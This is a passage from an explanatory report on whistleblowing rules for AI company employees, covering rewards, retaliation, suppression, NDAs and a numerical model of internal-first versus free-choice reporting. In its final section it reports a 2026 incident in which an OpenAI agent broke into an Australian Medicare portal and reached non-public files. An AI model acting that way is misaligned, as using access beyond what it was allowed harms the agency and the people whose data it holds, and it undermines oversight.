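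Dey and colleagues ran a better test, using decisions by three federal appeals courts in 1994, 2002 and 2007. Each decision increased what whistleblowers in that court's region could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. The 2002 decision, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. The researchers compared changes in the affected courts with changes in courts where the rules stayed the same. If larger rewards led employees to bypass their companies, the share who had reported internally first should have fallen in the affected courts.

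The number of lawsuits rose by 6.9%, but the share in which employees had first reported internally did not fall. In the analysis with the most controls, that share rose by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.3. This largely rules out a big drop, but not a small one, such as a fall of 1.5 points from the average of about 16.5% across courts and years.

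The test has two other weaknesses. The False Claims Act already paid rewards, so the researchers measured the effect of increasing them, not of introducing them. Larger rewards could also have led some employees to sue without first reporting internally, and others to sue instead of giving up when their internal reports failed. These effects could have cancelled out, leaving the overall share unchanged even though companies lost some early warnings.

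Employees who went directly to the authorities brought cases no weaker than those of employees who told the company first. About 31% of their lawsuits ended in a settlement, compared with about 25% for those who reported internally first, and the average settlement was about $15 million to $16 million in both groups. Companies that were warned early may have settled less often because they had time to correct the problem or prepare a defence.

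Employees who skip internal channels may also have good reasons. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance. Those companies were also less likely to investigate. Some of the reports that went to regulators instead would therefore have had little chance of success internally.

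Newer research on whistleblower rewards is mixed. A later statistical study of environmental whistleblowing by Iwasaki contradicts the idea that rewards discourage internal reporting, according to Whistleblower Network News' *International Criticism of Whistleblower Rewards Shown to Be Unsubstantiated*. The outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, and it calls the result a disproof, which is a stronger claim than one study can support.

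McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model by two accounting researchers, Zheng and Nan. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it externally. Moderate whistleblower rewards work well, but rewards that are too large give managers a reason to withhold the information, and the defect may go unfixed. The model does not show that real managers behave this way, but an AI company worried about external reports could similarly let fewer employees see the results of dangerous-capability tests.

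Rewards for external reporting can also prevent problems before anyone needs to report them. The National Law Review cites research finding that the Dodd-Frank incentives, when they first took effect, made large companies 12% to 22% less likely to commit fraud. A study that counts only reports would miss this benefit.

### What this means for AI safety concerns

The AI laws and bills covered so far protect employees who go to an authority but do not pay them. Since larger rewards did not noticeably reduce internal reporting in False Claims Act cases, protection alone seems unlikely to reduce it at AI companies. AI employees also have a reason to start internally, since most authorities cannot stop a release. But the exact percentages from fraud cases should not be applied to AI companies, particularly since some employees there don't know a reporting channel exists.

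It is harder to say whether AI companies would act on internal reports. Most of the concerns in the court studies were about fraud, where an investigator can compare a bill with the service the company provided. Many AI safety concerns are forecasts. An employee might predict that a model will help amateurs make a biological weapon, while managers accept the test results but think the risk is small. No investigation can settle who is right before the release. If the company marks the concern "unsubstantiated", that may only mean the harm has not happened yet.

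When an employee's concern is a forecast of harm, fixing the problem means changing the plan, for example by running another test, adding a safeguard or postponing the release. A company could record each concern, what it decided and why, then compare the forecasts with what happened later. It would need many cases to learn much, because even an accurate warning of a 10% chance of disaster will usually be followed by no disaster.

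Companies also have more incentive to fix some problems than others. A company benefits from acting on a report that an employee is stealing from it. The drug company employees, however, were often complaining about how their employer sold its products, and correcting the problem would have reduced its revenue. Delaying a profitable model would also reduce revenue, so the drug company interviews may be a better guide than hotline statistics, which combine both kinds of report. But the interviews cover only cases that ended in a settlement, so they cannot show how often drug companies acted on employees' reports.

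AI companies may also have much less time to fix a problem. The median fraud that internal sources detect has lasted 17 months, according to ProMarket. A company that finds fraud that late can still repay the money, but it cannot recall a model's weights once other people have copied them.

The evaluator is making a factual claim, that the safety report leaves out a test result, and a prediction, that the result makes the release too dangerous. A colleague can check the factual claim by comparing the report with the test results. None of these studies measured how often companies change their plans in response to this kind of prediction. The evaluator should therefore ask for separate decisions on correcting the report and on whether the release should go ahead. Otherwise, the company might add the missing result, close the case and release the model on schedule.

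## How do retaliation and suppression differ between internal and external reporting?

In studies that compare the two channels, employees who report externally generally suffer more retaliation than those who report internally. Much of the gap may arise because many external reporters had already told their employer, who ignored or punished them. Internal reports carry a particular risk of suppression because they can show the people responsible who has noticed the problem and what evidence exists.

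### Retaliation by channel

Joyce Rothschild, a sociologist, and Terance Miethe studied 394 whistleblowers and 218 people who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet. Rothschild told Joshi (2005), in *Whistleblowing is bound to increase*, that employers fired or forced out 69% of the people who reported internally and about 84% of those who reported externally.

Both rates are probably higher than those for whistleblowers in general. Rothschild found the participants through a support service that had received nearly 1,000 calls after a magazine printed its phone number, and people whose employers had thanked them had little reason to call. If the service mainly attracted internal reporters with unusually bad experiences, the true gap between internal and external reporting could be larger than 15 points.

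A meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, also linked external reporting to more retaliation, according to *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017). The meta-analysis, *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), used 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. But a correlation cannot show whether reporting externally caused the retaliation. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran also concluded that the whistleblower's circumstances at work might be the best predictor of retaliation.

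Vandekerckhove and Phillips followed people through several reports instead of sorting them into internal and external reporters. They used notes on 868 people who had raised a concern and phoned a British advice line (now Protect) in 2009 and 2010. For up to four attempts per person, they recorded who heard the concern and how managers responded. Managers' responses did not differ significantly between reports to a regulator and other reports. This is weak evidence that the channels are equally safe, because only 331 of the case files mentioned any response from management, and few of those covered later attempts.

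The timing of retaliation may also differ. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe an earlier study of 33 legal cases, in which employers tended to dismiss internal reporters immediately and external reporters after a while.

### What workplace surveys measure

Surveys of ordinary employees aren't limited to people who sought help, but their headline figures combine internal and external reports. These figures probably describe internal reporting better than external reporting, since in Australian research cited by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 97% of public-sector whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90% stayed there.

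The Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, surveyed 12,000 employees in 16 countries in 2024. Of those who had raised a concern about misconduct, 46% said they had suffered retaliation or some other disadvantage, according to Dental Nursing's *Bullying and harassment go unreported in the workplace*. The figure was 29% in Britain, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*, and about half in the United States, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The American figure is based on only about 115 people, because most of the 750 Americans surveyed knew of no misconduct.

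American retaliation figures have also changed a great deal. The *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US research organisation, put the retaliation rate at 44%, up from 22% in 2013. *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), from the Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, cites an ECI figure of 79% for 2020. Employers may have retaliated more, but a rise this steep suggests that changes in the questions or the sample also contributed.

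The measured rate of retaliation also depends on how it is defined. A. J. Brown's team at Griffith University studied 17,778 people at 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions* reports that 81.6% of the whistleblowers suffered some negative repercussion, but only 42% were treated unfairly.

At the low end, *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* found that about 8% of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation. Finding problems is part of auditors' job, so managers may see their reports as routine. AI evaluators might benefit from the same attitude when they report a test result, but perhaps not when they challenge a decision to release the model.

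At the high end, 71% of whistleblowers who contacted Protect in 2025 said they had suffered victimisation, suspension, dismissal or forced resignation. Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026) counts 3,589 new cases that year. Like Rothschild's participants, these callers had sought help, so the 71% figure is weak evidence about employees whose reports went smoothly.

Managers' attitudes may matter more than whether employees report internally or externally. ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture* (2024) found that 59% of employees who reported misconduct suffered retaliation where managers strongly discouraged speaking up, compared with 22% where managers discouraged it least. ECI's global survey covered more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries, according to corporate compliance writer Jaclyn Jaeger.

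### Why the two groups are hard to compare

External reports usually follow a failed internal one. In Vandekerckhove and Phillips' study, 868 people raised their concerns 1,516 times, and 80.7% of those attempts were internal. Line managers or more senior managers were the first to hear 74% of the concerns.

An example shows how this can distort retaliation rates. Suppose 100 employees report problems to their managers. The company fixes 70 of the problems but punishes seven of the employees who raised them. It ignores the other 30 and punishes 15 of the employees who raised those. The 30 employees whose problems were ignored then go to a regulator, and none of them suffers further retaliation. A survey that sorted people by their last report would find a retaliation rate of 10% for internal reporters and 50% for external reporters, even though all the retaliation came before anyone went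 to the regulator.

Retaliation can also lead employees to report outside the company. In Rothschild and Miethe's interviews, managers' attempts to discredit or punish employees often turned them into determined opponents of the company. This could help explain why the Ethics Resource Center (2014), now part of ECI, found more retaliation against people who had reported to more places. Employees may have gone to someone else after each punishment, though it's also possible that each new report provoked the employer.

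Employees who report externally may also have more serious concerns. *What Happens After Whistleblowing?* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and found that retaliation tended to be more extensive when the wrongdoing was serious or the wrongdoer was powerful. The same circumstances may make an employee doubt that the company will correct itself.

Reporting externally can still make retaliation worse. According to Smith, whom Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite, an employee who goes outside first may anger managers by ignoring the expected channels, while one who goes outside later may simply face more of the retaliation that had already begun. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow employees from their first report, record the date of each act of retaliation, and compare people with similar concerns. Edirisinghe and colleagues found that most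 studies instead question people only once.

Some employees who report externally are also missing from the data. If a regulator keeps an employee's name secret and the company never finds out who reported, the employee has no retaliation to report to a helpline. The available samples could therefore make confidential external reporting look more dangerous than it is.

### The risk of punishment and the chance of a remedy

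The channel least likely to lead to retaliation may not offer the best legal protection if retaliation happens. An employee with a supportive manager may run little risk by reporting internally, but if a more senior executive fired them for it, they would have no Dodd-Frank claim after *Digital Realty*. Someone who reports confidentially to an authority may have a stronger right to sue, but may find it harder to prove that the company knew about the report.

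| How the employee reports | Effect on the risk of punishment | Effect on a later claim |
|---|---|---|
| To a manager, under their own name | The company knows immediately who reported | A dated message helps prove that the company knew, but some laws don't cover internal reports |
| Through an anonymous internal channel | Lower unless the company works out who reported | The company may deny knowing who reported |
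| Confidentially to an authority | Lower while the authority keeps the name secret | More laws may apply, but the company may deny knowing about the report |
| To the press, under their own name | The company and future employers can find out | Often no claim, or one with strict conditions |

Confidentiality can make a retaliation claim harder to pursue. US law protects people who report tax violations to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but the IRS told GAO that secrecy rules prevent it from confirming to the Department of Labor that an employee gave it information. The employee may then need other proof of the report. OSHA, which handles these retaliation complaints, does not accept them anonymously or confidentially because it has to investigate what happened to a particular person. An employee who reported in secret may therefore have to give up that secrecy to seek a remedy.

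Even a good legal claim may not lead to a formal finding of retaliation. OSHA's retaliation findings fell from 44 in fiscal year 2018 to 23 in fiscal year 2023, although settlements became more common. The SEC had brought only five retaliation cases of its own by November 2024, and it cannot order a company to rehire a fired employee.

The law also has trouble addressing less formal retaliation. Edirisinghe and colleagues describe a study in which support from government agencies and campaign groups did not significantly reduce bullying of whistleblowers by their coworkers. An AI researcher might win compensation for dismissal and still find that nobody in a small industry wants to hire them.

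### How an internal report can lead to suppression

An internal report has to describe the problem well enough for someone to investigate it. If it reaches the people responsible for the problem, they learn what the employee has noticed and which records could prove it. They may also identify the employee, even if the report is anonymous, because only a few people knew the facts. They can then prepare an explanation, cut off the employee's access or destroy evidence before an authority knows what to ask for.

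Protect describes a case in luxury retail that involved the first two steps. A worker whom the charity calls Georgia saw her manager overcharge a customer and keep the difference. She reported him through the company's internal whistleblowing channel and asked the company to keep her identity confidential. Instead, it called her to a meeting with human resources and the manager, where she had to repeat her report in full. It dismissed her the next day.

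Georgia later won a five-figure settlement. British law sets its lightest conditions for protecting internal reports, but the company still exposed and dismissed her. Protect's account comes from the worker's side and does not mention lost evidence. But the manager learned at the meeting what an investigator would look for, and he had a chance to alter sales records or agree on a story with colleagues.

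A promise of confidentiality may come too late to keep a whistleblower's identity secret. Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that most people who used a specialist channel, such as a hotline or compliance office, had already raised the concern with someone else, often a manager. That manager could easily guess who had prompted an investigation. Investigators should therefore assume that others know who the whistleblower is.

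The survey of internal auditors suggests that, if management later identifies them, people who report anonymously may be more likely to face retaliation than those who complain openly. Specialists also told GAO that many employers can monitor staff communications and find evidence of a report. One said some organisations staff their reporting channels with someone known to retaliate.

Reporting to the top of the company doesn't always solve the problem. Michael Woodford, the chief executive of the Japanese company Olympus, raised concerns about payments to obscure companies in the Cayman Islands, first with the executive team and then with the board. Olympus dismissed him as chief executive. He then took his concerns to shareholders, some of whom demanded an investigation.

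At an AI company, the evidence might be test logs, prompts and a particular model version, all on the company's servers. Some employers in Vandekerckhove and Phillips' cases responded to reports by blocking access to emails or information. An evaluator who lost access could still describe a dangerous result from memory, but an authority might be unable to reproduce it without knowing which version and settings to request. The evaluator should therefore include the version and settings in the first report, so the company cannot later claim it did not know which records to preserve.

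Suppression usually means ignoring a concern rather than destroying evidence. In Vandekerckhove and Phillips' sample, the most common response to a concern was to do nothing. In 2025, 38% of whistleblowers who contacted Protect said their concerns had been ignored. Protect wants the law to require employers to investigate concerns. The House of Lords voted for stronger requirements of this kind in 2025, but the Commons overturned the amendment.

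### Agreements that discourage external reports

A company can also use non-disclosure agreements to discourage external reports before anyone has noticed a problem. GAO examined these agreements in its March 2026 report, interviewing officials at four federal agencies and specialists from six organisations that advise employers or whistleblowers. Most of the specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage people from reporting, even when a court would not enforce them.

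Two specialists said that lawyers' fees deter people who need advice on what an agreement allows. Many employees also don't know about the official alternatives. In a survey described in *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point*, more than 40% of respondents were unaware of government whistleblower programmes that offer confidentiality, legal protection and financial rewards.

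Federal Trade Commission (FTC) officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate, or had limited their cooperation, because of a non-disclosure agreement. Some agreements also require people to tell the company about any contact with law enforcement. The officials said this gives the company time to prepare its answers and shape its witnesses' testimony. The company may therefore hear about a concern first even where the law lets employees choose where to report.

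GAO chose the agencies and organisations for their experience and did not try to estimate how many reports these agreements prevent. Its findings are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show how large it is.

Declaring an agreement unenforceable mostly helps people who are already prepared to speak. Sayidali and colleagues argue that AI employees who are still deciding need more than that, because they may fear a lawsuit even if they would win it. The SEC can act against the agreement itself under Rule 21F-17, and by November 2024 it had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reports, including one that led to an $18 million penalty. OSHA will not approve a settlement of a retaliation complaint if its terms restrict future reports to the government.

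### How external reports fail

An authority can be too busy to notice a good report. SEC officials told GAO that two people submitted more than 14,000 tips in fiscal year 2024. The SEC now uses tests to block automated submissions. The IRS receives hundreds of purely speculative claims and spends significant resources answering them. AI agents could worsen this problem by producing large numbers of plausible but unfounded reports.

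Authorities cannot always keep an employee's identity secret either. If the IRS needs an employee to testify in court, their identity will be revealed, though officials say they try to consult the employee first. The SEC may have to produce documents that identify a source. The FTC warns that enforcement proceedings may reveal a person's name and complaint, and it has no legal authority to protect them from retaliation.

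An authority may also lose its independence. Mondaq's *How the government shutdown impacts whistleblowers* reports that the head of the US Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal employees who report wrongdoing, lost the job in February 2025. The office does not handle complaints from staff at private AI companies, but a new AI whistleblower office could be just as vulnerable to political pressure.

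Authorities' lack of expertise is a particular problem for AI. The IRS knows how to check a tax return, but few authorities can judge whether a test result shows that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. An authority that does not understand the result may ask the company to explain it. The company then learns about the report anyway, and the authority has to rely on the company's assessment of its own conduct.

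### How often authorities act on tips

GAO's report does not give the share of tips that lead to an investigation, and the number of awards is a poor substitute. Excluding tips from its two most prolific senders, the SEC made roughly one award for every 300 tips it received in fiscal year 2025. This ratio leaves out tips that the SEC investigated without making an award, and many awards are for tips from earlier years.

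Award counts can be misleading. At the IRS, the number of awards fell from 179 in fiscal year 2021 to 105 in fiscal year 2024, while the money recovered through whistleblowers' information rose from $245 million to $475 million. Authorities clearly act on some tips, but these figures do not measure how many good tips they miss.

Research is mixed on whether external reporting is more effective than internal reporting. A study of 33 legal cases found that external reports triggered investigations or changes more often than internal ones. Many of the internal reporters had complained to managers who were involved in the wrongdoing. But three other studies, of US federal employees and North American auditors, found no significant difference in effectiveness.

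Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that reports to regulators and other independent bodies seemed more effective than reports to managers. Specialist internal channels also led to more investigations, but whistleblowers did not trust the investigation in at least half of these cases. Overall, the share of people who said their report had stopped the wrongdoing or started an investigation they trusted rose from 16.1% at the first attempt to 24.7% at the second.

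Regulators were also less likely to do nothing if the person had already reported to someone else. An earlier internal report may help by showing the regulator that the company had a chance to act and didn't. But people with weak evidence may also give up after the first attempt, leaving regulators with stronger cases. The study cannot separate these explanations, and its sample, like others drawn from people who sought help, probably overrepresents cases where reporting failed.

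## When would an internal-first rule prevent more harm than a free choice of channel?

An internal-first rule prevents more harm if companies usually fix what employees report and seldom suppress it, and if few employees stay silent because of the rule. A free choice of channel prevents more if employees can tell which companies will listen. Nobody has measured these factors at AI companies, so the model later in this section uses invented numbers to show which of them matter most.

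### Who argues for telling the company first

Philosophers made the case decades before anyone worried about frontier AI. Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, proposed a rule of thumb that Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*. Engineers and other workers in large corporations may go public about an unsafe product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm
2. they have told their superiors
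3. their immediate superiors gave them no satisfaction, and they have exhausted the company's other channels, including the board of directors.

De George added two conditions for a moral duty to go public. Workers must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. The philosopher Sissela Bok also treated going outside the organization as a last resort in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980).

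Most writers who favour internal reporting allow exceptions. A research summary from EBSCO, which supplies databases to libraries, describes general agreement that people should report internally first unless someone is in immediate danger or the employer could use the warning to cover up evidence. Michael Davis goes further in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, arguing that the standard theory conflicts with what we know about real whistleblowing.

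According to the SEC, business groups asked for a firmer requirement when it was writing its award rules. A group led by the US Chamber of Commerce, along with AT&T and others, wanted it to deny awards to legal and compliance staff who had not first reported their concerns to the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or a director.

### The company can act fastest

An AI company can rerun a test, correct a safety report and postpone a release within a day. An authority would first have to find someone who understands the employee's report, and might then have to ask the company for access to the model. According to Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Orly Lobel favours internal over external reporting for most purposes, but accepts that it is "reasonable for an employee to step outside" when the company is unresponsive.

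But an organisation that can act quickly may not want to. At the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, consultants warned that unusually many newborn babies were dying. The hospital was in the best position to act. Instead, according to *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026), its executives sent the consultants to mediation with the nurse they had reported and made them apologise to her in writing.

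Junior employees may also be unable to reach anyone with the power to change a decision. The DC Bar, an association of lawyers in Washington, told the SEC that a junior auditor cannot change a client's behaviour if the senior auditors will not oppose the client's management. A junior evaluator at an AI company could face the same problem if the head of safety has already approved the release.

Speed is a good reason for employees to tell the company early. It is a weaker reason to require them to tell the company before they tell an authority, because the company can act just as fast if both hear of the concern on the same day.

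### The company can correct mistaken alarms

An evaluator may not know that a colleague found a fault in the test, or that another team has since added a safeguard. A short conversation inside the company could settle the matter, whereas an unnecessary external report would take up an authority's limited time. Beri and Baker, for example, cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sort through tens of thousands of tips a year.

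An authority can also ask the company for an explanation. When the SEC decided not to require internal reporting, it noted that its staff may contact a company and describe an allegation to it, according to the law firm Cooley's *Final Whistleblower Rules*. A direct external report can therefore still give the company a chance to correct a misunderstanding. Because the authority has already recorded the concern, the company would find it harder to drop the matter without explaining why.

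Laws can discourage careless reports by requiring a reasonable belief, without an internal-first rule. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, defines this as what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. An evaluator might not meet that standard if they could easily have checked whether a colleague had already corrected the test, but probably would if their managers had refused to explain the result.

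### Secrets need more protection from publication than from regulators

Internal reports keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details inside the company. This is a much stronger reason to restrict disclosure to the public than to regulators. In *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) distinguishes between reporting internally, to regulators and to the public, and considers public disclosure to raise the most ethical questions. De George's conditions also concern going public, so they do not justify requiring employees to exhaust internal channels before speaking to a regulator in confidence.

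According to the Institute for Law & AI, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from civil and criminal liability if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act doesn't require them to tell the company first. But it doesn't protect disclosures about dangers that break no law, which is a serious gap for AI evaluators.

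A secure government office could reduce the remaining risk. Bullock and Arnold think a designated office or hotline would reassure companies that officials will not leak their secrets to competitors, and reassure employees that someone will use the information. The office would also need procedures for passing urgent reports to people who can act on them. They warn that governments might ignore critical information without such procedures.

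Publication is harder to contain than a report to a regulator. If an employee publishes the prompts that made a model explain how to produce a pathogen, nobody can undo the disclosure. Even a mistaken public report that reveals no technical details can damage a company before it has time to respond. The case for making employees try another channel first is therefore much stronger when they want to go public, but that channel could be a regulator instead of the company.

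### Complicated conditions deter employees

Under an internal-first rule, employees have to answer several legal questions at a stressful time, such as how long to wait and whether an exception applies. If they get one wrong, they may lose their protection.

The SEC received complaints about vague wording when it proposed letting certain staff use information only after their company had failed to disclose it within a "reasonable time". Whistleblowers' representatives said people would not risk their careers without knowing whether they qualified. Companies feared it would let employees decide for themselves when a reasonable time had passed. The SEC agreed that clearer rules would help both sides.

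Employees who expect the company to ignore them have a further reason to stay silent. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were discouraged by doubt that anyone would act, about as many as feared retaliation. Everyone in the sample eventually reported, so the figure is weak evidence of how many others gave up. If the law requires employees to start with the channel they trust least, some will never get to the next one.

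Tom Devine, an American lawyer who works with whistleblowers, told Canadian legislators in testimony published by openparliament.ca that word of retaliation against the first people who report spreads quickly and teaches everyone else to keep quiet. Under an internal-first rule, employees who saw a company punish a colleague for an internal report would know that they had to take the same risk before going outside the company.

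### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how these arguments fit together. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate how AI companies behave. The model counts only real problems and uses four probabilities:

- **f** is the chance that the company fixes the problem after an internal report.
- **s** is the chance of suppression if the company does not fix it.
- **r** is the chance that a direct external report gets the problem fixed.
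- **r′** is the chance that an external report works after an internal report has failed, provided that the company has not suppressed the concern.

Under an internal-first rule, the problem can be fixed in two ways. The company may fix it, with probability f. If it doesn't, the employee may still be able to go to an authority, and the authority may succeed. The total chance of success is:

f + (1 − f)(1 − s)r′

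Suppose that f is 0.4, s is 0.5, r is 0.5 and r′ is 0.4. Employees report 100 problems internally, and the company fixes 40. It suppresses 30 of the other 60, and employees take the remaining 30 to an authority, which gets 12 of them fixed. The internal-first rule therefore results in 52 fixes, for a score of 0.52. If employees had taken all 100 problems straight to the authority, it would have gotten 50 of them fixed, for a score of 0.50.

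With the other numbers unchanged, internal-first beats direct external reporting only if f is above 0.375. The general formula for this threshold is:

(r − (1 − s)r′) / (1 − (1 − s)r′)

The table shows how it changes with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Internal-first wins if f is above |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers: s = 0.5, r = 0.5, r′ = 0.4 | 0.375 |
| The company never suppresses a concern: s = 0 | 0.17 |
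| The company usually suppresses concerns it does not fix: s = 0.9 | 0.48 |
| The authority is weak: r = 0.2, r′ = 0.16 | 0.13 |
| The authority is strong: r = 0.8, r′ = 0.64 | 0.71 |
| The failed internal report strengthens the later one: r′ = 0.6 | 0.29 |
| By the time the employee can go outside, it is too late: r′ = 0 | 0.50 |

The row for a weak authority gives the best argument for an internal-first rule at AI companies, because few authorities can currently stop a release. If an external report has only a 20% chance of working, even a fairly unresponsive company may be a better place to start. That argument would weaken if a government gave an authority more power and expertise, so an internal-first rule that made sense today could become harmful after a law like the FRONTIER Act took effect.

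### How many witnesses the rule can afford to lose

The comparison so far assumes that the same number of people report under either rule. Suppose instead that half of the employees who witness a problem report it when they can go straight to an authority, but only 40% do so under an internal-first rule. The chance that a witnessed problem gets fixed is then:

- 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 under internal-first
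- 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 with direct external reporting.

An internal-first rule now prevents less harm than direct reporting, although each report is slightly more likely to succeed. For the rule to match direct reporting, about 48% of witnesses would have to report. If only 40% did, the company would have to fix about 53% of the problems it heard about, instead of 37.5%, for the rule to match.

Even this comparison favors the rule too much, because it assumes that everyone with a free choice goes outside. Devine told the Canadian legislators that more than 90% of employees go to their boss first. Suppose 90 of every 100 employees who report do this voluntarily, and the other ten go directly to an authority. With the starting numbers and f = 0.4, a free choice of channel fixes 51.8 problems on average. An internal-first rule raises this to 52 if all 100 still report. If the rule deters just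 one of them, the total falls to about 51.5.

An internal-first rule can prevent very little additional harm when most people already report internally first. It could prevent more if the few who go outside first are unusually likely to be wrong about their company, but they may also be the people with the best reasons to avoid reporting internally.

### What employees' judgment is worth

A free choice of channel lets employees use what they know about their managers. Suppose the company will fix a problem with probability 0.7 in half of all cases and 0.1 in the other half. The average is still 0.4, so an internal-first rule scores 0.52 overall, but it scores 0.76 in the favourable cases and 0.28 in the others.

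If employees could tell these cases apart, they would go to the company in the first and to the authority in the second, and free choice would score 0.63. If they judged correctly three times out of four, it would score 0.57. Free choice would do better than the rule if employees were right more than about 54% of the time.

An employee who goes straight to an authority when the company would probably have listened reduces the chance of success from 0.76 to 0.50, and one who trusts the wrong manager reduces it from 0.50 to 0.28. Free choice cannot prevent the second mistake, and an internal-first rule makes everyone report internally first, even employees who distrust their managers.

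The greater danger for free choice is that employees may all make the same mistake. After a public scandal, for example, staff at several companies might stop trusting managers who would have fixed the problems they raised. If everyone went directly to the authority, the score would fall to 0.50, slightly below the score for internal-first. Published figures on how companies handled earlier reports would help employees avoid this mistake without taking away their choice.

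AI employees may know more about their company than about the authority that would receive their report. According to Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, California's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert, but an employee would still have to guess whether that expert could assess a particular test. This uncertainty gives employees another reason to start internally even without a rule.

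### The rule can change how companies respond

The model treats f as fixed, but a company may take an internal report more seriously if it knows the employee can go elsewhere. Katyal notes that supporters of whistleblowing argue that companies monitor themselves more when they know someone could expose them.

Ercole's mathematical model of the National Health Service shows why. Managers decide whether to uphold a report or reject it. They reject it if upholding it would cost more than the combined value of:

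- the benefit of upholding a genuine report, multiplied by the chance that it is genuine
- the penalties and lost reputation they would suffer if the rejection came to light, reduced by how unlikely and how distant that exposure is
- the future harm that upholding the report would prevent.

A direct route to an authority makes exposure more likely and faster, so it should make managers less willing to reject a good report. Closing that route, even temporarily, has the opposite effect. If an internal-first rule reduced f from 0.4 to 0.35, its score in the illustrative model would fall from 0.52 to 0.48, below the score for direct reporting.

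Ercole also shows why protecting employees may lead to more reports but not more action. Colleagues who confirm a report draw attention to their own conduct, so they may stay silent even if they believe it. Managers then see an unsupported accusation and reject it. At an AI company, everyone who helped write a misleading safety report would have this reason to stay silent. Ercole suggests an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, modelled on the leniency competition authorities offer cartel members.

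Free choice could sometimes make companies respond worse. Managers who expect employees to contact a regulator might involve lawyers earlier or put less in writing. Ercole's model is a theory about hospitals and does not measure these effects at AI companies, but it does show that a comparison of two rules should not treat f as a fixed feature of a company.

### Waiting periods and model releases

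Whistleblowing rules often come from fields where wrongdoing lasts years. Beri and Baker found a median duration of three years among the cases of continuing wrongdoing whose end date they could establish. A company that takes 75 days to investigate such a problem delays the remedy only slightly. But by late 2026, leading AI companies were sometimes releasing new models only weeks apart, so a 75-day wait could span several releases.

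The table uses the evaluator case, in which the release is three weeks away, and assumes the company releases another model every four weeks after that. The two proposals come from comments on the SEC's award rules.

| Waiting period | What has to wait | Releases before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (Ohio) | A protected report to an authority | 0 |
| 75 days (DC Bar proposal) | Auditors' and lawyers' submissions to the SEC | 2 |
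| 90 to 180 days (other proposals) | Use of information by compliance and similar staff | 3 to 6 |
| 120 days (SEC rule) | Awards for compliance staff and auditors | 4 |
| Up to 3 months and 7 days (EU directive) | Ordinary route to public disclosure after a direct report to an authority | 3 |

Only Ohio's wait applies to ordinary employees who want protection for reporting to an authority. The other waits affect money or publication, so they do less damage than an internal-first rule with a wait of the same length would. If a legislature copied one of the longer waits into such a rule, the evaluator could not make a protected external report before the release unless an exception applied.

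If the wait lasts past the release, r′ falls to zero in the model. The internal-first score then equals f, because the outcome depends entirely on the company. At f = 0.4, the rule scores 0.40, compared with 0.50 for direct reporting. An external report after the release could still help the company's future customers, but it would come too late if someone had already copied the AI model's weights or used it to cause harm.

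The problem remains even when releases are further apart. A company can use a new model internally long before selling it, and an employee who notices a danger at that stage may have no release date to warn an authority about.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in 2026 shows that a company can know about a problem for weeks before an authority does. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public as well as public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives this timeline:

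- **18 June:** The agent gained access.
- **Mid-August:** OpenAI discovered this while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare payments.
- **11 September:** Someone at the agency read the email.
- **15 September:** The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security.
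- **22 September:** The agency first contacted OpenAI for details.

The government received the email 84 days after the breach. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said this took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*) and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). But OpenAI says it did not know about the breach for the first two months, so the delay it could have avoided was closer to four weeks.

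OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A company can investigate in good faith while the people at risk still know nothing, and this is a more ordinary cause of delay than a cover-up. The accounts do not describe managers ignoring an employee's warning, so the case is not evidence of suppression.

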